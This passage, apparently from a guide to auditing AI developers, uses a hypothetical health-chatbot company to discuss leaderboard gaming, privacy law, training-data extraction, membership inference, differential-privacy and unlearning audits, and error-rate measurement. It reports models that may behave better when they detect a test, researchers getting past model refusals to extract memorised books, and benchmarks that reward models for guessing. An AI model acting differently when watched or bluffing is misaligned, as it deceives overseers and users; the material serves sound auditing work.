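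The paper's remedy is to mix in check questions, for which the auditor already knows the model's answers. Larkfield's auditor could get those answers by running a saved copy of the model on some of the applications. If the developer alters m of n answers, and the auditor notices any altered answer to its k check questions, the chance of catching the developer is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. If Larkfield altered 20 of 2,000 answers, its auditor would catch it about 40% of the time with 50 check questions and about 95% of the time with 300.

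### Leaked questions and chosen results

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers care about a great deal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

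To see how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

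Singh and colleagues also studied the effect of training on data from the test. They raised the share of Arena data in one part of a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because differences in quality could not explain the differences in scores.

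Larkfield could do the same with its health tests, and the auditor might never notice. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) explains that an auditor with the code and training data can find edits a developer made by hand to a model's weights to pass a test, but there is no edit to find if the developer trains many models and keeps the one that happens to do best. Even retraining the chosen model with the same code and data would not reveal the others.

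The records Larkfield has preserved are therefore useful only if they include every version. To check this, the auditor can compare the declared training runs with the computing time Larkfield's machines used. If the machines ran for 90 days and the declared runs account for only 70, the other 20 need an explanation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of accounting but warn that it is technically difficult to do well.

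Fresh questions are the best protection against leaks. The auditor's clinicians write 500 new health questions and keep them secret until Larkfield has stopped changing the release version. If the chatbot gets 3% of the old questions wrong and 8% of the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked into its training data. The new questions might be harder, so other clinicians should rate the difficulty of both sets without knowing which is which. Each set is safe to use only once, unless the auditor runs it where Larkfield cannot see it. Brundage and colleagues say companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluators' data.

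The auditor should also trace some of Larkfield's published figures back to the raw logs. Suppose Larkfield reports 40 errors in 1,000 health answers, or 4%. The auditor asks for the original questions, the full answers, the graders' marks and the version of the model, and finds 1,060 answers. Someone had dropped 60 questions as "unclear" after seeing the results, and the chatbot had got 25 of those wrong. The true figure is 65 errors in 1,060 answers, or 6.1%, which is over the promised limit.

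### When a model behaves differently in tests

Some models can detect signs that a prompt is a test, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Those rates could mean that the model rarely deceives people, or only that it rarely does so when the situation looks like a test.

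This matters more for some of Larkfield's promises than for others. A question about the dose of a common painkiller looks much the same whether an auditor or a patient asks it, but an elaborate scenario designed to get the chatbot to help a poisoner looks like a test, even to a person.

A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that a scenario seems artificial. An auditor with access to the raw chains of thought can count how often this happens and compare the model's behaviour with and without such remarks. But a model may respond to signs that a scenario is artificial without mentioning them, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the signs didn't affect its behaviour.

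Real conversations provide a better check, because the people in them were not testing anything. Larkfield could list all the conversations in a given month and give the auditor a hash of the list. The auditor would draw random numbers to pick 2,000 conversations only after receiving the hash, so Larkfield could not have tailored the list to the draw. The auditor would also compare the length of the list with the number of conversations in the server logs.

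Before anyone reads the conversations, Larkfield's software should remove names, addresses and contact details. It should keep age, sex, pregnancy and current medicines, because the right answer to a health question often depends on them. Some people will still be recognisable, for example from a rare illness, so graders should read the conversations on Larkfield's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and take no copies. If the chatbot does clearly worse in these conversations than on similar test questions, the auditor should rely on the conversations and find out why the results differ.

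### Who decides how much access is enough?

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, said its members bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The right depth depends on the model, how people will use it, the risk and the assessor's qualifications.

Independent researchers agree with much of this. Charnock and colleagues also match access to risk, using three levels. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, partial access to the model's internals would suit a large jump in abilities, and white-box access with comprehensive information would suit the largest jumps or release decisions that depend on the result. Both sides also recognize the limits of documents, which the Forum acknowledges describe how a system should work, not how it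 works in operation.

They differ most on who decides how much access outsiders get. In the Forum's account, the developer chooses when to involve outsiders and how much to show them. The Forum says that repeating a developer's tests requires a near-identical model and full documentation, which are often difficult to provide, and that exact repetition may be impossible where it would expose secrets. Brundage and colleagues want agreed rights of access and independent mediation of disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

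The Forum is right that some secrets are worth protecting, but that only justifies restricting how an auditor sees the evidence. Its members are also the companies that would have to give auditors access. Its report covers extreme risks and leaves out wider auditing, so it offers little guidance on Larkfield's promises. The three levels do not fit all of those promises either, because the levels depend on how capable a model is. Even a minor update can break the opt-out promise if Larkfield trained it on new chats.

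A sensible arrangement would be for the auditor to list, before signing the contract, the access it needs to check each promise, and for Larkfield to choose how to protect its secrets. If Larkfield then refuses to allow any search of its training files, even one run by its own engineers on its own premises, the auditor can still report on the health answers, but it cannot confirm that Larkfield kept its promise to the users who opted out.

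## Auditing privacy compliance

A privacy audit must separately assess whether the developer had the right to collect and use people's data and whether the finished model reveals it. If Larkfield trained on a thousand opted-out chats, it would have broken its promise even if the model never repeated a word of them. Training only on chats from users who had agreed could still produce a chatbot that reveals one user's HIV diagnosis to a stranger. The auditor assesses lawful use mainly from the company's records and tests the model for leaks.

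### Was the data lawful?

The criteria depend on where the users live. In the EU, they come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the national regulators who enforce it sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how regulators should apply the GDPR to AI models. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover data that developers collect from the web. The Board adopted them in July as a draft for public consultation, so details may change.

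| What the auditor checks | Evidence | How Larkfield might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source | List of sites and datasets, with collection dates | It scraped a patients' forum that blocks scrapers |
| Legal basis | Written assessment from before collection | It wrote the assessment after training |
| Notice | Privacy policy in force on the day | The policy mentions "improving our services" but not training |
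| Opt-outs | Opt-out log and training files | Choices made in the phone app never reached the export software |
| Retention | Dates of stored chats | It still holds chats three years after promising to keep them for one |
| Deletion | Deletion requests, copies and backups | A deleted chat survives in a filtered copy |

The EDPB wants developers who scrape data to decide what they need before collecting anything. It also wants them to leave out sites used mainly by minors and sites whose owners clearly object to scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors. Larkfield's auditor could pick 200 sites from the list of sources and check what each site's robots.txt file contained on the day of collection.

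A developer also needs a legal basis to use personal data. Consent is rarely available for scraped data, because the developer has no contact with the people concerned, and the EDPB does not accept the lack of a robots.txt file as consent. Most companies rely on "legitimate interest" instead. They must have a real and lawful interest and need the personal data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. An auditor can check whether the facts in the company's assessment are true, but can't settle that last condition as a court could. If the assessment relies on Larkfield removing names from chats, the auditor should search the training files for names.

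Larkfield has a harder problem with its own users' chats, because many of them are about health. The GDPR prohibits companies from processing health data unless a specific exemption applies. The EDPB also cites a court ruling that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The draft guidelines on scraping may allow some leeway for sensitive data that a developer tried to avoid, but the developer of a health chatbot is hardly trying to avoid health data. The most obvious exemption is explicit consent, which a user who never opened the settings page has not given, so Larkfield could break EU law even if it honors every opt-out.

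The notice a developer must give depends on how easily it can reach people. In one EDPB example, a developer scrapes 20 years of posts without direct identifiers, and a public notice is enough if the developer also takes steps to protect people. In another, a developer collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses, and has to tell each of them. Larkfield can tell its own users when they sign up.

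People can object when a developer relies on legitimate interest, so the law may require an opt-out even if the company hasn't promised one. To check deletion, the auditor could take 50 past requests and search for the chats in every place Larkfield keeps copies.

### Tracing the chats of users who opted out

The main test of Larkfield's opt-out promise is a complete comparison of its chat records with its training data. But the comparison software can easily miss a chat if an earlier step translated it, shortened it or removed names from it. The auditor should therefore also trace a sample of chats by hand.

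The auditor draws 300 users at random from those who opted out before the training run began. For each user, an engineer finds the original chats, traces them through every export and filter, and searches the training files for distinctive passages. A match on "How much ibuprofen can I take?" does not show that the text came from this user, since thousands of people may have typed it. The engineer counts a match only if an account number or an unusual passage ties it to the user and the training log shows that Larkfield used the file.

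Suppose 6 of the 300 users have chats in the training set. That is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. One confirmed case is enough to show that Larkfield broke its promise, but the sample also lets the auditor estimate how many users were affected. If 200,000 users opted out, the best estimate is that Larkfield trained on the chats of 4,000 of them, with a plausible range of roughly 1,400 to 8,600.

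The auditor can also use the six cases to help work out what went wrong. If all six people opted out in the phone app, the auditor should look at everyone else who opted out there. The cases also test the matching software. If it found only four of the six, the complete comparison is probably missing other chats too, and Larkfield needs to fix the software and rerun the comparison.

Tracing a sample of users can reveal a breach but can't prove that Larkfield kept the promise. If the auditor had found no cases among the 300 users, the true rate could still have been about 1%, or 2,000 people.

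### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The EDPB wants regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, so a developer cannot rely on a general argument that the model contains no personal data because its weights are only numbers.

A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. This has to hold for every one of those people, against all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice therefore cannot be anonymous. A public model may have to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use.

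The developer has to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB tells regulators to look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used privacy-protecting training methods, and who tested the model, when and with what results. If a regulator still cannot confirm that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed in this duty.

If Larkfield trained on data unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, using the model may also be unlawful, and an employer that ranks applicants with it should have made appropriate checks on how Larkfield developed it. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB thinks the earlier breach should not affect its later use. A developer that has mishandled data therefore has a strong reason to claim anonymity, so an auditor should be especially sceptical of the claim when tracing the records has gone badly.

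The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another consultation draft, give a more precise test. Data is safely anonymous if nobody can use it to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. For AI models, inference is probably the hardest of these to judge. If the chatbot states that a named 70-year-old takes blood pressure medicine, the statement may only reflect what is common among 70-year-olds. The EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the model, one trained with the person's data and one without. If only the first produces the statement, it came from the person's chats.

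A successful attack on one person can defeat a claim of anonymity, provided the attacker has good reason to trust the result. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make such attacks cheaper, so a model may now fail an audit it passed last year.

### Getting training data out of a model

Memorisation means that a model's weights encode particular pieces of training data, and extraction means getting the model to output them word for word or nearly so. In a standard test, testers give the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

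In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers got around the refusals with a simple technique that others had published. They counted only long passages that closely matched the book. From the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

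The researchers used different settings for each model, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models. The models may also have memorised more of the book than the numbers show. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is partly a result of its refusal to continue after the first chapter.

A famous novel is an easy target because the web is full of copies and quotations, while a private chat may appear in the training data only once. Repetition can expose personal details too. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on data containing planted biographies. With its 8-billion-parameter model, one kind of attack on email addresses succeeded 86% of the time for biographies repeated many times. Larkfield's auditor should therefore look for duplicates, such as a medical history that one user pasted into 30 chats.

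A simple prompt can be enough to extract personal data from a model. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. Its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers checked each address against that data because a model can easily produce plausible addresses that don't exist.

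A match can still be a coincidence. If everyone at a company has an email address of the form firstname.lastname, a model can produce a real one without having memorised it. The auditor therefore needs a comparison group. Larkfield could hold back 1,000 randomly chosen chats from training, with the users' permission, and the auditor could try to extract both these and 1,000 chats that Larkfield did train on. If the model completes 9 of the chats it was trained on and 1 of the held-back chats, about 8 of the 9 are probably due to memorisation.

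If the test extracts no chats, a filter may be blocking them, so the auditor should repeat the test on the model without its filters. The auditor may also have used the wrong prompts. The EDPB warns regulators that a model's resistance to well-known attacks is not evidence that it can resist others.

### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to guess whether the developer trained on it. A correct guess can itself breach privacy. If Larkfield trained a model only on chats from an addiction service, anyone who could show that a person's chat was in the data would learn that the person had used the service.

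Models tend to give a higher probability to text from their training data, but they also give a high probability to any ordinary sentence. In the strongest attacks, the attacker corrects for this by training reference models on different samples of similar data, some of which include the record being tested. The attacker then checks whether the target model more closely resembles the models trained with the record or those trained without it.

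In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a record was in a model's training data, on an unusually large scale. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million passages of web text each. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random record from the training data higher than a random record from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

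With normal training, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. The attack worked better when a model was trained on the same data more than once. For one small model, training on half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack.

This is mildly reassuring for users, but it doesn't much help an auditor rule out a leak. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for most of their attacks. If Larkfield's pre-training costs $60 million, training 128 models of the same size would cost about $7.7 billion. Cheaper attacks without reference models often do little better than guessing, so when one fails, it may simply be too weak to detect a leak.

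Some attacks that take little compute have looked much better than they were, because researchers compared older text from the training data with newer text from outside it. The attacks could then succeed by detecting the age of the text. An auditor who compared Larkfield's 2026 chats with its 2027 chats would make the same mistake.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well membership inference worked and whether they could extract the same data. A model that passes one test could therefore fail the other. Even when the average success rate of an attack is low, a few people with very unusual chats may be easy to identify.

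Membership inference is also a poor way to prove a breach of the opt-out promise. With an AUC of 0.7, the attack compares a record from the training data with one from outside it and ranks the wrong one higher 30% of the time. An auditor who can search the training files can check directly whether a record is there.

### Differential privacy and marked records

Because nobody can try every attack, some developers use a training method that limits what any attack could reveal. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data will barely change the probability of any outcome. If M is the training method, x and x′ are two datasets that differ only by one person's data, and S is any set of outcomes, then

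P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the probability can change, so a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. Suppose that if Larkfield had not trained on Ana's chat, an attacker would have a 10% chance of concluding that it had. If Larkfield did train on it, that chance is at most about 16% with an epsilon of 0.5 and about 74% with an epsilon of 2, ignoring delta.

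Differentially private training usually caps how far each training example can shift the model's weights at each step, then adds random noise. An auditor should check whether the privacy guarantee covers a person or a single chat. If epsilon, the limit on privacy loss, is 0.5 per chat and Ana has ten chats in the data, the guarantee for all ten together could be as weak as an epsilon of 5.

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on epsilon, but a bug in the software can make the proof irrelevant. An audit works from the other direction and finds a lower limit. Such audits used to need hundreds of training runs, which would be absurdly expensive for a large model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do it with one. For Larkfield, it could work like this:

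1. Before training, the auditor writes 400 fake chats and flips a coin for each. Heads means that the chat goes into the training data, and tails means that it stays out.
2. Larkfield trains the model as usual.
3. The auditor gives each fake chat a score, for example based on how probable the model considers its text.
4. The auditor guesses that the 100 chats with the highest scores were in the data and the 100 with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

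If the guarantee holds and δ is negligible, each guess has at most an e^ε / (e^ε + 1) chance of being right. This limit is 62% when ε is 0.5 and 88% when ε is 2.

Suppose the auditor gets 150 of the 200 guesses right, or 75%. At 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least about 69%, which implies an epsilon of at least ln(0.69 / 0.31), or about 0.8. If Larkfield had promised an epsilon of 0.5, this result would refute that claim, because the auditor would do this well only about once in 10,000 audits if the claim were true.

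If Larkfield had promised an epsilon of 2, the same result would neither refute nor prove the promise. The true epsilon could be 5 if the auditor's way of scoring the chats was poor. Refuting the promise would take about 185 correct guesses out of 200. Even 200 correct guesses would show only that epsilon is at least about 4.2, so an auditor needs more guesses to detect very weak privacy.

Steinke and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested an image classifier. They had a proof that epsilon was at most 4, and their audit showed that it was at least 1.8. Adding more fake records does not necessarily close the gap. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) identifies interference between records as the main obstacle. Each added record affects the model, which makes the effects of the others harder to detect.

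Marked records are useful even if the developer promises no particular epsilon. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested a Google model that they had trained further on the Enron emails. They had a language model write unusual but realistic fake emails, put 3,000 of them in the training data and kept another 3,000 out. For each fake email, they compared the probability the Google model gave it before and after the extra training. This needs no reference models, so it would be practical for an auditor to do the same for Larkfield's post-training.

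Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding the marked records to the training data for the real model, so that the audit applies to what the public will use. The auditor therefore has to write the records before training begins. These records should be unusual, because unusual records are the easiest to detect and the audit should reflect the people most at risk.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested synthetic data, artificial examples that a model generates after training on real ones, which the EDPB suggests as a way to use less personal data. When they trained a second model only on synthetic emails, they could still find traces of the marked records used to train the first. So if Larkfield claims that it trained only on synthetic chats, the auditor should ask whose chats it used to make them.

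### Checking that data is gone from a model

The EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It says machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove the influence of particular data, could become an alternative to retraining or output filters if it can one day guarantee deletion.

Unlearning is hard to verify because the influence of one chat is usually tiny and spread across billions of weights, so an auditor can't inspect the model and see that the chat is gone. Ideally, the auditor would compare the model with one that Larkfield had trained without the chat, but the purpose of unlearning is to avoid the cost of training that second model.

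Testing the model's outputs can't settle the matter either. The developer may only have taught the model to refuse requests for data it still contains. Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly a whole novel from a model that refused at first. And if the chatbot correctly guesses that a user has diabetes, it may be relying on what it learned from other people's data rather than the user's.

Auditors can run a better test with marked records. Suppose Larkfield trained on 100 of the auditor's fake chats and never saw another 100. The auditor scores all 200 and correctly sorts 150 of them as trained on or unseen. The auditor then uses ordinary user accounts to request deletion of the 100 that Larkfield trained on, so that Larkfield can't give them special treatment. If the auditor can still sort 130 correctly, the deletion has left clear traces. If the number falls to 104, which is close to chance,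 the deletion has probably had a real effect.

The auditor needs the score from before the deletion for comparison. If they could sort only 104 correctly at the start, getting 104 afterwards would not show that the deletion worked. A good result covers only the fake chats and one method of attack. Real chats may be harder to remove, especially if the user repeated the same details in several of them.

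Retraining from a saved copy that predates the chats is expensive, but the auditor can verify it with file hashes and training logs. Larkfield could delete the chats of the six users in the sample from its files within days, find the thousands of other users who are probably affected, and keep all their chats out of the next model. Until Larkfield retrains the current model, the auditor should not certify that the users' data is gone from it.

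## Auditing the accuracy of what a model says

Larkfield promised that at most 5% of its chatbot's answers to health questions would be wrong. An auditor can check the opt-out promise against company records, but checking this one requires someone who knows the right answers to compare them with the chatbot's. What counts as an error, which questions are sampled and who marks the answers could each change the result from a pass to a fail.

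### Four ways an answer can fail

The auditor should count four kinds of failure separately:

- The answer contains a false statement, such as a maximum dose that is twice the real one.
- The answer cites a source that does not support it, or credits a claim to someone who never made it.
- The answer used to be right but is now out of date, perhaps because a regulator has since withdrawn the medicine.
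- The chatbot refuses to answer a reasonable question.

False and outdated answers clearly count against Larkfield's promise. A correct answer with a useless citation probably doesn't, though the user cannot check it. A refusal is not a wrong answer, but including refusals in the total lowers the error rate. Suppose the chatbot gets 40 of 1,000 questions wrong and refuses another 300. Its error rate is 4% of all the questions but 5.7% of the 700 it answered. Larkfield's promise is about answers, so the auditor should use the 5.7% figure and publish the refusal rate next to it.

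*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of news answers and shows why separate counts matter. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four AI assistants. The questions came from audiences' searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

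They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracies, including misquotations, at 20%. The table gives the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues. Its last column leaves out misquotations.

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
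| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, although its small lead over Perplexity could be due to chance. The 76% figure alone would mislead readers about how often Gemini got its facts wrong.

The broadcasters had a stake in the ratings, because they were judging how assistants used their own journalism and they want more control over that use. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' sources where possible, which most users wouldn't do. The results are also old, since developers have replaced their models since the study, but the EBU was still citing them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Even between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and its part of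 this one, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

The assistants in the news study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, which is good for users only if the assistants could answer correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that common tests teach models to guess.

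Some false answers start in pre-training, because a model cannot infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's mathematical analysis predicts that the pre-trained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

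Suppose two chatbots each know the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One guesses on the remaining 100 questions, and the other declines to answer them.

| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with 9 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 930 | 70 | 0 | 930 | 300 |
| Declines | 900 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 900 |

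The usual scoring puts the guesser ahead, even though it gave 70 people false information. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t, and setting the penalty to match, so that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 90% gives the penalty of 9 in the table.

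The argument about incentives is convincing, but the researchers did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less. Changing benchmarks may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident ones, which also encourages bluffing.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, which tests factual recall in several fields, does penalise errors. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, as of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and gets 79% of the questions right. It gets about 12% wrong, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. The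 questions are deliberately difficult, so the 12% is a poor measure of how often a chatbot misleads ordinary users.

Larkfield's promise creates the opposite incentive, because Larkfield could easily keep it with a chatbot that refused every difficult question. The auditor should therefore test the chatbot on questions that a competent nurse would answer, and report how many it refuses.

### Voting answers before the midterms

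In November 2026, NPR reported on a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned from Dewey Square Group, a consultancy. The nonprofit's founder writes in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) that the researchers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools common questions about 63 close races.

In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions resulted in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

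Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, the interface that programmers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report.

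Another test found Claude well behind ChatGPT. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models questions about ten states for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers as accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they also used an API for both models, which they warn may lack the instructions and filters of the public products. Because the same flaw could have skewed both tests, the nonprofit's own comparison is the better reply to Anthropic.

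An auditor inside the company could settle such a dispute quickly by putting the same 500 questions through the website and the API on the same day, and having people mark the answers without knowing which interface they came from. If Larkfield's chatbot does better on the website, its promise to the public should be judged by the website's figure. Businesses that build products through the API would still want to know the API's figure.

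OpenAI objected instead that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair criticism of NPR's own test, in which reporters pressed five chatbots to suggest candidates and got past most refusals by saying they were in a hurry. The objection is weak for the nonprofit's test, which took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

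### Choosing the questions

Autocomplete suggestions are a reasonable substitute for real questions, but people writing to a chatbot add details and ask follow-up questions. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted election officials about what voters ask, but they too used single questions with no earlier conversation.

The user's account can also affect the answer. Hsu's New York Times article, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, describes MIT research on this problem. *AI and Elections*, by the States United Democracy Center, used several set-ups, including a private browsing session and an account with a history of reading sites sceptical of elections. Larkfield's auditor can avoid most of this guesswork by drawing real conversations at random and marking each answer in context, including the user's earlier messages.

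A random sample may include too few of the questions that matter most. The auditor can deliberately include more of them, then adjust the overall error rate to reflect how often users ask them. In the earlier example, where a fifth of health questions were about doses, the chatbot got 14% of those and 2% of the others wrong, or 4.4% overall. If dose questions make up half of the sample, the raw error rate is 8%, which would be unfair to Larkfield. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of real use brings the overall rate back to 4.4%.

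Without that correction, a test on difficult questions can't give a typical error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues picked their ten states partly because voting rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, and they say their results do not estimate performance nationwide.

### Marking the answers

Before marking anything, they wrote full reference answers from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and likely changes in the law. Larkfield's auditor should do the same with clinical guidelines and date each reference answer. The journalists in the news study judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments did not count against the assistant.

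Two clinicians should mark each health answer separately, and a third should decide when they disagree. Five minutes per answer may be enough to spot a wrong dose, but won't be enough to check every citation. Journalists in the news study said a thorough check of one answer could take several hours. The auditor could check the citations in a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 answers and report that result separately.

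Auditors should also mark an answer by what could happen to someone who followed it. De la Fuente and colleagues separated inaccurate and outdated answers from those that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a step officials require to accept a ballot. In English, 12% of answers were inaccurate or outdated, and 16% were correct but incomplete. An incomplete health answer can also be dangerous, for example if it gives the right dose of ibuprofen but doesn't mention that people with stomach ulcers should avoid it.

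Counting dangerous and trivial errors separately is clearer than combining them into one score, with perhaps ten points for a dangerous error and one for a trivial error. The weights would be arbitrary, and most readers would never look at them. Suppose the chatbot gets 80 of 2,000 answers wrong this year, five of them dangerously, and 70 of 2,000 wrong next year, 20 of them dangerously. Its error rate has fallen from 4% to 3.5%, but it makes four times as many dangerous errors.

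### When software marks the answers

Clinicians cannot mark thousands of answers every time Larkfield updates its chatbot, so the auditor will probably use another language model as a grader. The grader will make mistakes, but the auditor can measure how often it makes each kind and correct for them.

Suppose the grader marks 120 of 1,000 answers, or 12%, as wrong. From earlier answers that clinicians also marked, the auditor knows that it catches 90% of wrong answers and passes 95% of right ones, so it wrongly flags the other 5%. If the true error rate is r, the share it flags should be

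0.90r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.85r.

Since the grader flagged 12% of the answers, the error rate r is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 8.2%. That means about 82 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The grader flagged 74 of those, along with 46 correct answers.

The correction is decades old. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a confidence interval that allows for two sources of uncertainty, one of which is the sampling of answers. When a random sample of n answers gives a share p, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 12% plus or minus 2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.85 increases the margin to 2.4 points, so the interval for the corrected rate runs from about 5.9% to 10.6%, and Larkfield seems to have broken its promise.

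The other source of uncertainty is the grader. If the auditor estimated its 90% and 95% from 200 wrong answers and 400 right ones, the margin becomes

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/1000 + r² × 0.90 × 0.10/200 + (1 − r)² × 0.95 × 0.05/400) / 0.85,

or about 3.3 points. The interval now runs from about 4.9% to 11.6%. Larkfield still does not pass, because the whole interval would have to be at or below 5%. But the result no longer clearly refutes the promise, and the auditor should be surer than this before reporting a false accuracy claim that could lead to legal action.

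Most of the added uncertainty is about how often the grader passes right answers, because there are so many of them. If clinicians checked another 400 right answers and the grader still passed 95%, the interval would narrow to about 5.3% to 11.1%. Running the grader on another 1,000 of the chatbot's answers would narrow it about as much and cost far less, if the grader again flagged 12%.

Clinicians could resolve this more directly by marking the 120 flagged answers. If they confirm that 74 are wrong, at least 7.4% of the sample is wrong, and the interval for that figure starts at about 5.8%. Errors the grader missed could only raise the true rate, so this would be enough to show that Larkfield had broken its promise. To show that Larkfield had kept it, the clinicians would also have to look for errors among the answers the grader passed.

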